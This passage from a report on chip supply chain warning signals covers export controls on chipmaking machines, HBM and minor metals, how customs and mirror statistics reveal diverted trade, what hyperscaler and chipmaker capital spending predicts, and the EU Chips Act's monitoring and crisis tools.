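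Kleinhans is right that the orders were not a response to the Dutch rule, though Chinese buyers may have expected something like it. They may also have pressed for early delivery, which ASML could provide because customers elsewhere were postponing their own machines. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 24% to 46% in one quarter, according to TechNode's *China’s imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023). Imports of Japanese chipmaking equipment grew fastest in July, when Japan's controls began, and in December. The deadlines probably explain much of the surge's timing but less of its total size.

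Imports continued after the licences ran out, because the restricted models were only part of the trade. China imported 32 machines in January and February 2024, a 256% increase on a year earlier according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket* (2024), though fewer than at the end of 2023. With machines still arriving and many of the restricted models already installed in Chinese fabs, the country's chip output did not suffer in early 2024.

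### Seven million stacks of memory

Chinese companies began buying more HBM from Samsung early in 2024. By August the Taipei Times was reporting that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling it because they expected American controls, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. The United States announced the controls on 2 December and applied them from 31 December, as Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China* reported.

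Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers that December. SemiAnalysis put the total Chinese stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, according to The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025). If the 7 million are part of that total, Chinese firms bought more than half of their stockpile in the last month.

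Korean trade data could not have shown this clearly, because HBM shares a customs code with other memory and $1.4 billion is only about a fifth of the roughly $7 billion of chips that South Korea sold China in January 2024. The drop afterwards was easier to see, with Korean chip exports to China falling 22.5% year on year in January 2025 and 31.8% in February, according to Silicon UK's *South Korea Sees China Chip Exports Slump*.

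Part of the trade may have moved to another customs code. The American rule covered HBM sold on its own, and memory already packaged with a processor would normally count as a processor in customs records. A fall in memory exports can therefore overstate how much memory the buyer has lost. SemiAnalysis claimed that Samsung's memory was still reaching China indirectly, and Samsung declined to discuss its customers.

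### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

Nine months after the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and machines, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced the country's first major mineral controls of this period, which required exporters to obtain licences for 14 gallium and germanium items. Deloitte's *China imposes export controls on gallium and germanium related Items* (2023) matches these items to Chinese customs codes. *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025) traces the later steps up to the truce of October 2025.

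| Announced | Measure | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | 29 days |
| 20 October 2023 | Licences for graphite | 42 days |
| 15 August 2024 | Licences for antimony | 31 days |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | None |
| 4 February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, indium and three other metals | None |
| 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | None |
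| 9 October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths; rules for foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | 30 days for the five elements |
| 30 October 2025 | Truce; China agrees to suspend some of its controls | Not applicable |

China's December 2024 ban came one day after the US package restricting HBM, and its February and April measures each came within two days of new US tariffs. From late 2024, US announcements were a better warning of new Chinese controls than anything in the trade data.

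On 9 November 2026, China extended the pause on its October 2025 rare earth controls until 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November, it extended the pause on its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) links both dates to the wider truce with Washington.

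American buyers still face restrictions during the pause. VOA (2026) quoted Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund as stressing that the ordinary licence requirement remains. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, confirms that the ban on sales to American military users also stays in force.

The monthly figures show how the controls affected exports. The 2023 figures cover metal that customs classed as wrought, while later reports list only "gallium" or "germanium", so the two periods may not be exactly comparable.

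| Month | Gallium exports | Germanium exports | Gallium price outside China, per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 5,150 kg | 8,630 kg | |
| August 2023 | 0 | 0 | |
| September 2023 | 0 | 1 kg | |
| April 2025 | 4,777 kg | | |
| March 2026 | About 5,300 kg | 998 kg | About $2,100 |
| April 2026 | 3 kg | Under 2 kg | |
| May 2026 | 6,000 kg | None to Japan | |
| June 2026 | | | $2,250–$2,925 |

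Foreign buyers rushed to stock up in July 2023, and germanium shipments more than doubled from June, according to The Star's *China exports of germanium, gallium products stall in August* (2023). Exports then fell to zero in August, the first month of the licensing system. This is weak evidence of an embargo, because MOFCOM can take 45 working days to decide an application. CNN's Laura He reported that MOFCOM had already approved some applications when the August figures came out.

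The collapse in exports in April 2026 was harder to explain, because China had announced nothing new. A metal dealer cited in Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen export av Ga och Ge i april* said it could reflect a political decision, slow licensing or a temporary disruption. Nurmamat (2026) reported in *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* that China sent 6,000 kg of gallium to Japan in May, its first shipments there after a four-month halt over a political dispute. Japan was the only destination that month, and all 3 kg exported in April went to Malaysia. The United States therefore received no gallium directly from China in either month, even though China had suspended its ban. This suggests that the January deadline may change less than the headlines suggest, at least for gallium.

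Sources disagree about China's gallium exports in 2025. Wachtmeister found that exports of unwrought gallium were close to zero throughout the year, while Asian Metal's *Gallium Industry Annual Report 2025* reports that exports of gallium metal rose 20.6%. The two figures probably cover different customs codes. A claim that China has stopped exporting a metal is hard to interpret unless it specifies the code.

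Comparing gallium prices inside and outside China helps distinguish withheld supply from a worldwide shortage. Fastmarkets, which publishes metal prices, put gallium at $2,250 to $2,650 a kilogram in Rotterdam in mid-June and at $288 to $296 in China, according to the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Γάλλιο: Γιατί ανεβαίνει η τιμή του* (2026). The Chinese price was falling at the time, whereas a worldwide shortage should have raised both prices. Tom's Hardware's *Chip material prices double* (2026) also lists the closure of aluminium smelters in the Gulf as a cause, but this can't explain why gallium was about eight times as expensive in Rotterdam as in China.

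A country's total exports can hide restrictions on individual destinations. China's exports of rare earth magnets reached a record in the first half of 2026, even as it held back supplies to the United States and, from January, to Japan (Hsiao, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, 2026). Shipments to the United States then fell 20% from July to August, to 512 tonnes (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026).

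High prices have encouraged buyers to adapt. In the report that Kitco republished, a source at one optics company told Reuters that it had halved its germanium use in 18 months. Other firms buy the metal before they finish designing the product it will go into. Adding new production takes longer. S&P Global expects gallium capacity outside China to grow from about 5 tonnes a year to 386 tonnes by 2030, which would still leave China supplying 65% of foreign demand.

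### Following goods through third countries

When a country bans exports to another, the goods may still get there through a third country. Analysts look for this by comparing one country's reported exports with its partner's reported imports, a method called mirror statistics. Suppose China reports sending 100 tonnes of a metal to Thailand and none to the United States, but the metal is then shipped on to an American buyer. If the importer declares China as the origin, US records will show imports from China that Chinese records don't list as exports to the United States. If the importer declares Thailand instead, analysts have to check whether Thailand could have produced that much of the metal.

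Chinese antimony, a metal used in flame retardants, batteries and some chips, appears to have reached the United States through other countries. BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China’s export ban* (2025) found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in almost the previous three years combined. Each country had one antimony smelter, Mexico's had only just reopened, and neither country mined much of the metal. Both had become top-three destinations for Chinese antimony, though neither was in the top ten in 2023.

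Shipping documents show that a Chinese-owned company in Thailand sent at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The documents don't prove that the metal was Chinese, but MOFCOM complained in May 2025 that foreign firms were colluding with Chinese lawbreakers to evade the controls.

Gallium is easier to hide because buyers need so little. An American trader described getting about 200 kg a month from China through another Asian country, in packages labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. That is about 2,400 kg a year, equal to roughly a tenth of American imports in 2025. False labels put the metal under the wrong code in the exporter's records, so mirror statistics may reveal it only if the final importer declares it correctly.

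American gallium imports more than doubled during the year of the ban, from 11,000 kg to an estimated 25,000 kg, while reported consumption stayed at about 19,000 kg. The stocks that consumers report to the Geological Survey did not rise, so some of the extra metal probably went to dealers or other buyers outside the survey. China's ban made gallium more expensive for American companies but did not reduce the amount they could buy.

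Most gaps between two countries' records have innocent causes. Import values often include freight and insurance, while export values usually don't. A cargo that leaves in late May might arrive in June. Exporters often record the next port, such as Singapore or Rotterdam, because they don't know where the goods will end up. Two customs offices may choose different codes for the same item. Comparing weights over several months removes some of these problems. Refining can also legally change a metal's country of origin. Canada and Germany supplied 44% of American gallium imports from 2021 to 2024, though neither produced any of the raw metal in those years.

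AI servers are even harder to track because they share a customs code with ordinary servers, and Malaysia and Singapore import many AI servers for their own data centres. Value per kilogram can help tell the two types apart. As an illustration, a server with eight accelerators might cost $300,000 and weigh 130 kg, or about $2,300 a kilogram, while an ordinary one might cost $10,000 and weigh 20 kg, or $500 a kilogram. But a rise in Malaysia's imports of expensive servers doesn't show whether the servers stay there.

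For this reason, Epoch AI drew its evidence on accelerators diverted to China mainly from indictments and journalists' reports. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over about $390 million worth of servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. The investigation began with an anonymous tip. Customs data can help investigators decide which routes to examine, but they generally need invoices, serial numbers or witnesses to prove where the chips went.

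### How much warning the records gave

| Case | First unusual month | Figures available | What had happened, or happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | July 2023 | About 20 August | The Dutch rule took effect 12 days later; no quick shortage followed |
| Gallium and germanium | August 2023 | 20 September | Exports had stopped 50 days earlier |
| HBM | December 2024 | From 1 January 2025 | The American rule had applied since the previous day |
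| Antimony through third countries | December 2024 | Early February 2025 | Supply continued, at record prices |
| Gallium | April 2026 | About 20 May | A Japanese buyer paid $2,925 a kilogram 30 days later |

Only the April 2026 gallium figures gave the public much new information. They came out about a month before the high-priced sale that Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported. But exports resumed in May, so a government that had declared that exports were under embargo would have been partly wrong. In the first three cases, the restriction was public before the unusual figures came out, and the figures mainly showed how buyers had responded. The press reported HBM stockpiling almost five months before the December shipments could have appeared in Korean data.

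Customs data warn best about slow changes. Taiwan's growing dependence on Qatari helium was visible for years before the war. They can also help when a government holds back supplies without saying so, provided that users have enough stock to last until the figures come out. American gallium consumers reported 3,400 kg in stock at the end of 2025, which at the normal rate of use gives:

time to survive = 3,400 ÷ 19,000 × 52 = about 9 weeks

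If all imports stopped on the first day of a month, Chinese customs figures would confirm it about seven weeks later, which would leave two weeks to find another supplier. Dealers' stocks would add some time.

If China tightened its controls at either January deadline, the 10th or the 27th, its country-by-country figures would probably not show the effect until about 20 March, 69 or 52 days later. The December figures are due around 20 January, before the second deadline, and will show whether American buyers stocked up ahead of it. Magnets and antimony will be more useful to watch than gallium, because direct gallium shipments have already stopped and can't fall further.

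## What capital spending shows in advance

Spending plans can become public years before the factories they pay for open, and therefore long before the factories' output appears in customs records. Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as fabs, machines and data centres. The biggest buyers of AI accelerators are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that four of them (Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet) spent more than $210 billion on capex between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

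### From a budget to a delivered chip

The delays below are approximate. Some steps overlap, because chipmakers order machines before the building is ready.

| Step | Usual time until the next step |
|---|---|
| A hyperscaler forecasts its spending | Little or none; it has often ordered the chips already |
| A chip designer reserves wafers, memory and packaging | Months to more than a year |
| TSMC or a memory maker decides to expand | Months if it has an empty building, two years or more if it needs a new one |
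| It orders machines | Three to eight months for many tools, one to two years for EUV |
| It installs and tests them | A few months for packaging, about a year for a new fab |
| The new lines start work | Four to six months until accelerators reach customers |
| The hyperscaler records the capex | |

Capital spending occurs at both ends of the chip supply chain. Chipmakers' purchases of machines should lead to new supply in about a year. Hyperscalers record accelerator purchases months after the chips were made, so their spending forecasts for the coming year are more useful as an early warning.

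### What the hyperscalers plan to spend

| Company | July–September 2026 | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

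The October forecasts add up to $720 billion to $740 billion, at least 12% more than the January forecasts. To meet them, the four companies have to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion by the end of December. Alphabet alone needs to spend $63 billion to $73 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). That would be at least 23% more than it spent in the previous quarter, so late deliveries could easily make it miss its forecast.

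The companies have described their 2027 spending plans only in general terms. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, expects a significant increase and promised details with the next results, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in total. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

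Other buyers are growing too. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) puts planned capex at $92.5 billion for Oracle, $85.6 billion for SpaceX, $38 billion for CoreWeave and $27 billion for Nebius. Adding these to the four hyperscalers' capex gives about $970 billion, but that total is too high because CoreWeave and Nebius rent computers to larger companies, so the same GPU can be counted in both the owner's capex and the tenant's. In addition, Oracle's figure runs to May 2027.

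The 30% rise in Microsoft's total capex over the past year understates how fast its demand for chips was growing. Capex rose from $34.9 billion to $45.2 billion in the latest quarter, and the share spent on short-lived assets, mainly processors, rose from half to about three-quarters. Spending on those assets therefore nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on buildings and other long-lived assets fell by about a third. Microsoft may be running down its supply of empty data centres, or other companies may be building more of them on its behalf.

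### What each disclosure measures

Microsoft's $45.2 billion in capital spending includes new finance leases, which are rental contracts so long that accountants treat the assets almost as purchases. Its cash payments for property and equipment were $39.4 billion, up 103%, while total capital spending rose 30%, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) reported that Microsoft attributed the difference to a smaller share of leases and the time between receiving goods and paying for them.

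Meta (2026) instead counts the principal it repays on finance leases each year. A $10 billion lease would therefore enter Microsoft's capex all at once and Meta's over many years. Published figures for Amazon's latest quarter range from $75.8 billion to Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion, which includes finance leases. These differences don't matter to an analyst who follows one company with one measure, but they can create false jumps when someone switches measures or adds up figures from several companies.

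Some data centre construction barely appears in the capex of the company that will use it. Meta owns a 20% stake in projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. Its partners will pay about $33 billion of that, and Meta will start renting the buildings in 2028 and 2029.

**Purchase obligations** are contracts to buy things later. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that the company had $1.08 trillion of obligations at the end of September. Purchase obligations made up $924 billion of that, and leases that had not started and other obligations made up $152 billion. Meta has committed to about $825 billion, according to *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (Portfolio.hu, 2026). These sums are firmer than forecasts but stretch over many years. Readers can't convert them directly into a number of accelerators, because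 Alphabet's include energy and chips that it intends to sell, and Meta's include computing that it will rent.

**Prepayments** are payments a buyer makes to a supplier before delivery. They are stronger evidence of demand than an order because the buyer has money to lose, but companies seldom disclose in their accounts which part a prepayment is for.

Rising inventories are an ambiguous signal. Alphabet's inventory rose because it was preparing to sell its TPUs to other companies. A chip designer's may rise because it has secured scarce memory or because customers have stopped buying, and sales in the next quarter usually show which.

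### Budgets at TSMC and the memory makers

In October, TSMC kept its 2026 capital spending budget at $60 billion to $64 billion while raising its sales growth forecast to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It spent about $41 billion in 2025. The company said it was too early to give a figure for later years. 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026) lists forecasts for TSMC's 2027 capital spending of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an analyst average of $75 billion.

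When machines are scarce, a chipmaker's capital spending partly reflects what its suppliers can deliver, so its plans can change without a change in its budget. TSMC's Cliff Hou said that by July the company's expected need for equipment had reached 1.9 times its original estimate, Tom's Hardware reported. Its 2026 budget has grown by only about 15% since January, when it was $52 billion to $56 billion. Much of the extra equipment presumably can't arrive this year and will be paid for in 2027 or later.

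The three memory makers are harder to compare:

- Samsung spent about 53 trillion won ($37 billion) in 2025, roughly 90% of it on chips. This covers its foundry as well as memory. In March 2026 it planned to spend more than 110 trillion won on plant and research combined, up from about 90 trillion.
- SK hynix said in January 2026 that its capex would rise considerably. Since late 2024 its stated policy has been to keep investment at around 35% of revenue on average, which ties its spending to memory prices.
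- Micron's financial year ends around the start of September. It spent $13.8 billion in the 2025 financial year and by March 2026 planned more than $25 billion for the next one.

None of these budgets lists HBM spending separately. SK hynix can also move wafers between HBM and ordinary memory without spending much, so its capital spending is a better guide to total memory supply in a year or two than to the number of HBM stacks.

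### Machine orders

ASML no longer publishes its quarterly orders. ASML (2026) reported the last figure, €13.2 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025, including €7.4 billion for EUV machines. From 2026 it reports only its backlog, the value of undelivered orders, once a year. The backlog was €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, and the next figure is due in January.

The company had a reasonable argument for stopping, which was that a few large contracts could swing the total. In the third quarter of 2024 it reported orders of €2.6 billion, about half what analysts expected, and its shares fell 16% in a day. Orders rose to €7.1 billion the next quarter and sales grew by 16% in 2025, so a government that took the third-quarter figure as the start of a slump would have been wrong.

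But ASML's last surge in orders was an early sign of higher sales. Orders rose from €5.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (ASML, 2025) to €13.2 billion in the fourth. About three quarters later, sales were 55% higher than a year before. ASML itself underestimated the increase, forecasting 2026 sales of €34 billion to €39 billion in January but expecting €44 billion to €45 billion by October.

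Outsiders now have to rely on sales figures and managers' statements. Tom's Hardware reported that memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter, or about €3.9 billion, and that ASML's memory-related sales should rise by about 75% in 2026. This is the clearest public sign that more memory capacity is on the way. These figures measure revenue, so part of the rise could come from higher machine prices.

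SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, publishes industry-wide sales figures for chipmaking machines. The figures count invoices, mostly for machines that have shipped, so they lag orders but lead new chip output. SEMI also published North American orders until 2017. One reason for caution about its forecasts is that in December 2025 it expected equipment sales to grow about 9% in 2026, to $145 billion, while ASML's sales now look set to grow 36%.

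### A simple model of new capacity

A chipmaker's capacity grows when machines that it bought earlier start work:

new capacity = earlier equipment spending ÷ cost per unit of capacity

The delay covers delivery, installation and testing. Suppose TSMC's CoWoS capacity grows evenly over a year from 106,000 wafers a month to 227,000, an increase at the wide end of published estimates. TSMC would have to add 121,000 wafers of monthly capacity, or about 10,000 each month. At an illustrative cost of $80,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, the machines would cost $9.7 billion, or about $810 million a month. That is plausible, since TSMC planned in January to put 10% to 20% of its capital spending into packaging, testing, mask-making and smaller items.

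Now suppose every machine due after the third month arrives two months late:

| Month | On time | With the delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 136,000 | 136,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 146,000 | 136,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 156,000 | 136,000 | 20,000 |
| 9 | 197,000 | 177,000 | 20,000 |
| 12 | 227,000 | 207,000 | 20,000 |

Once the delay has taken full effect, output is about 20,000 wafers a month lower, because TSMC is two months behind on an expansion that adds 10,000 wafers of monthly capacity each month. Over the year it packages about 171,000 fewer wafers, 8% of the total. With 15 accelerators to a wafer and a packaging yield of 95%, that is about 2.4 million fewer accelerators. The loss would be smaller, or zero, if memory limited production more than packaging did.

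The delay in this example is realistic. Tom's Hardware reports that equipment that used to arrive in three to six months can now take as long as eight. A company that had planned on six months could get its machines two months late, unless it saw the change coming and ordered earlier. TSMC seems worried about this. It has reportedly placed this year's orders at existing prices, without its usual haggling over discounts and extra features.

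In the formula, if machines cost 10% more, the same $9.7 billion buys 110,000 wafers a month of new capacity, and TSMC ends the year at 216,000. Real expansion is less smooth, because a packaging line can't start until all its essential machines have arrived.

### Did capex predict earlier shortages and slumps?

The 2024 total for the hyperscalers follows from Fitzgerald's comparison with the latest quarter. The other figures are rounded from company accounts.

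| Capex, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hyperscalers | 150 | 150 | 250 | 410 |
| TSMC | 36 | 30 | 30 | 41 |
| Micron (financial years) | 12 | 7 | 8 | 14 |

Memory makers spent heavily in 2021 and 2022, just before demand for phones and PCs collapsed. This capital spending helped cause the glut behind the 2022–2023 memory slump, but it was a poor warning because it would have been sensible if people had kept buying PCs at the pandemic rate. The later spending cuts were no better as a warning, because prices had already been falling for months when Micron announced its deepest cuts in September 2022 and SK hynix said a month later that it would more than halve its investment. Samsung kept its spending roughly level and then lost about 15 trillion won on chips in 2023.

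Inventories gave slightly better warning than capital spending. Micron's rose from $4.5 billion to $6.7 billion in the year to September 2022, and the increase was already visible in its June accounts.

Capital spending was a misleading indicator of the 2023–2024 packaging shortage. Hyperscaler spending was flat in 2023, and Meta was cutting its forecasts. TSMC's capex fell in 2023 and again slightly in 2024, while customers urgently needed more CoWoS packaging. Packaging was too small a part of TSMC's budget for the total to reveal anything about it.

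Nvidia's purchase obligations gave a better signal. Its commitments for inventory and manufacturing capacity rose from $4.9 billion in January 2023 to $7.3 billion in April and $11.2 billion in July. The April figure came out in late May, with a sales forecast that astonished investors. By the summer, TSMC acknowledged that it couldn't package enough chips, so anyone reading Nvidia's accounts closely had a few weeks' notice of the shortage.

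The memory shortage of 2025–2026 is the best example of capital spending predicting a shortage. In 2024 hyperscalers' capital spending rose by two-thirds, while Micron's was still a third lower than in 2022. Both figures were public by early 2025, more than six months before the prices of ordinary memory jumped that autumn. Epoch AI dates the tightening of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply to the first quarter of 2025, so the warning there was much shorter.

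Professional analysts had most of these numbers, and some drew the opposite conclusion. In September 2024, Morgan Stanley's *Winter Looms* predicted an oversupply of HBM and cut the bank's target price for SK hynix shares by more than half. Choosing the right comparison is easy in hindsight. The same gap between buyers' and suppliers' spending existed at TSMC in 2024, but advanced logic did not become a bottleneck until 2026.

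On this record, capital spending can show that demand is outgrowing investment somewhere in the chain, perhaps a year or two ahead. It has been a poor guide to which part will run short and when. Total budgets were least useful for predicting shortages in small, specialised stages such as packaging, where they did the most damage.

### False signals

Companies often announce projects they never build. Intel promised a €17 billion fab complex in Magdeburg, Germany, in 2022, raised the figure to about €30 billion in 2023 and cancelled the project in 2025. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Five months later it invested $30 billion. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, SpaceX plans capital spending of $278 billion in 2027, more than three times its 2026 figure and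 more than Amazon's. A government should give little weight to such a plan until the company has signed contracts for the chips and the power.

A company can also spend less than it forecast because supply is short. Microsoft expected to spend $50 billion in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion. Its head of investor relations said other companies had delivered capacity late, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Microsoft then cut its 2026 forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* explains that the delay concerned contracts to rent GPUs from outside providers. The chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% in the same quarter, so a capacity shortage is a more convincing explanation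 than weak demand, which capex alone could have suggested.

Double ordering inflates order books in a shortage. If a buyer needs 100,000 memory stacks and expects to receive 65% of what it requests, it has a reason to request about 154,000. Once supply catches up, it can cut its order by 35% without using any fewer stacks. If it has also stockpiled stacks, it may stop ordering for a while. Suppliers then see orders crash even though the number of accelerators in use hasn't changed.

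Price rises inflate capex too. Hood said Microsoft's spending included higher costs for memory and storage, as 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, reported. Suppose the four hyperscalers' capex grows from $730 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027, an increase of 37%. If the things they buy cost 20% more on average, they get only 14% more of them:

1.37 ÷ 1.20 = 1.14

HBM prices are expected to roughly double in 2027, so higher prices could account for a large part of next year's record capital spending. Counting accelerators, megawatts or wafers instead of dollars avoids this problem.

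Suppliers sometimes finance their customers' orders. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have indicated they would buy up to $5 billion of the shares Meta is selling, partly to pay for data centres. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and lost both the sales and the loans when those customers failed. The Meta deal is much less alarming because $5 billion is under 4% of Meta's planned capex for 2026 and Meta has a large advertising business. Nvidia's investments in AI companies that have yet to make a profit look more like Lucent's loans.

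Money flowing from customers to suppliers is a healthier sign. Epoch AI cites reports that large customers have offered to finance new production lines at SK hynix and even to pay for the EUV lithography machines. These offers suggest that the customers don't expect the memory shortage to end soon. They can't add to the memory supply until SK hynix accepts them and ASML delivers the machines.

### Lasting demand or a bubble?

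Those who think demand will last can point to customers who are already paying. In the third quarter, revenue grew 39% at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and 103% at Google Cloud. AWS's backlog of signed contracts more than doubled to $578 billion, and Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft is still short of capacity. If the hyperscalers had bought too many accelerators, some should instead be idle, and cloud companies should be cutting prices to fill them.

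Sceptics look at how the companies pay for their capex. The four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Alphabet's capex of $51.4 billion exceeded the $42.3 billion its operations brought in, and it raised $41 billion by selling notes and shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend about $163 billion more cash than they generate in 2027.

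Alphabet's position is less precarious than this suggests. A one-off European fine accounted for $5.2 billion of its $9.1 billion shortfall, and the company had $265 billion in cash and securities. Companies that depend on borrowing have less room for error. Oracle expects its capex to peak in this financial year and the next, and has promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through its 2030 financial year.

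The sceptics' better argument is about who the cloud customers are. Microsoft's backlog was flat at $677 billion in the third quarter, and the value of newly signed contracts fell 12% from a year earlier. In January Microsoft said about 45% of its backlog came from OpenAI. A contract with a company that relies on investors depends on that company's next funding round. If some of those investors are chip suppliers or cloud providers, their money can help create both the demand and the evidence for it.

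Several kinds of data would help to separate the two readings:

| Data | If demand lasts | If it is a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | Keeps growing quickly as new capacity opens | Slows while capacity keeps growing |
| Cloud backlog | Grows, with more of it from profitable customers | Shrinks, or depends on a few AI companies |
| Rent for older accelerators | Falls gradually as better chips appear | Falls suddenly as owners compete for tenants |
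| Chip designers' inventories | Rise in line with sales | Rise while sales stall |
| Supplier prepayments | Customers keep making them | Customers ask for refunds or delays |
| Capex below forecast | Deliveries are late and revenue is strong | Chips are available and nobody wants them |

The present figures fit real demand better than a bubble that has begun to burst, because the shortages are physical and paying customers are using the capacity. The figures are a much weaker guide to 2028. Memory makers and TSMC are deciding now how much to build for that year, using forecasts from customers who may not be able to raise the money to pay for what they forecast.

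If the spending collapsed, accelerators would at first be plentiful and cheap, but shortages could follow. Memory makers cut investment after the slump of 2022 and were short of capacity within three years. A larger bust could also bankrupt small suppliers of film, glass cloth or machine parts that nobody could quickly replace.

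## How governments combine the data into warnings

Governments have the same public data as the bank analysts who misjudged the memory market, plus a few private sources such as licence records. They must decide which combination of signals justifies a warning. The European Union has the most formal system for chips. The United States, South Korea and Japan rely more on surveys, watch lists and subsidy conditions.

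### The European Union's monitoring system

The European Union's *Chips Act* (2023) supports chip research and factories, and its third part covers monitoring. The European Commission, the EU's executive, tracks early warning indicators and reports to the European Semiconductor Board, where officials from all 27 member states meet. National authorities list the important companies on their territory and alert the Commission to serious risks. Chip companies and their customers can also report disruptions through a pilot scheme, according to eeNews Europe's *EU launches semiconductor supply chain alert system*.

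The Commission's main analytical tool, SCAN (Supply Chain Alert Notification), uses trade data to combine measures of lasting risk, such as import concentration, with alarms for price rises and large falls in volume (Ciani, 2023). Ciani applied it to 74 products, from raw materials to finished goods, and rated ten of them at medium risk using 2021 data. Because SCAN relies on customs codes, it can't separate HBM from the memory in phones. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, warned that any single indicator gives only a partial picture and recommended combining several.

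The Council, in which the member states vote, can declare a crisis only if a shortage prevents the supply or repair of essential products in critical sectors such as energy, health or digital infrastructure. A shortage that only delayed new AI data centres might not qualify. The Council had not declared a crisis by the end of November 2025. Some disruptions did not qualify because they affected sectors not listed as critical. During the Nexperia dispute, the 27 member states were too slow at assessing evidence together, so the Commission formed a task force of experts from eight of them.

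The European Court of Auditors (2025) found some progress on monitoring but judged that the crisis mechanisms were not ready to use. The Commission's own later evaluation, whose survey of industrial users received seven responses, was only slightly more positive. The Commission could already demand information from companies in a crisis, but it had not yet written the rules for priority orders, which would make a factory serve critical customers first. The factories concerned will not be running before 2028. Lotito (2026) adds in *The European Chips Act*, a review for the European Parliament, that monitoring still concentrates on manufacturers and customs data, while information on materials, machines, design software and chip users is scattered.

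Priority orders would do little for AI, because even the most advanced of the first four projects to accept the duty to fill them, TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, will make chips at 12 nm and above. *Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #3*, an analysis by the think tank SNV, called the law's crisis tools ineffective and urged governments to work on prevention.

### What the planned revision would change

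In November 2025, officials from all 27 EU countries rehearsed their response to a fictional chip shortage. They concluded that they needed authority to collect reliable data before a crisis as well as during one. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), proposed in June, would provide some of that authority.

| Stage | 2023 law | Proposed revision |
|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | Companies choose whether to answer | The same, with a new data platform |
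| Alert | The board holds an extra meeting; answers are still voluntary | The Commission can require answers from companies outside the platform |
| Crisis | Companies must answer; priority orders and joint purchases become possible | Largely the same |

Companies would share aggregated data on the platform. Its operators would use the data to model the supply chain, run stress tests, publish a dashboard for members and warn them of risks. The operators would also have to tell the Commission promptly about any current or expected disruption. After an alert, the Commission would call a board meeting, consult other countries and ask national authorities how well prepared the key companies were. The board could also discuss buying chips or materials jointly.

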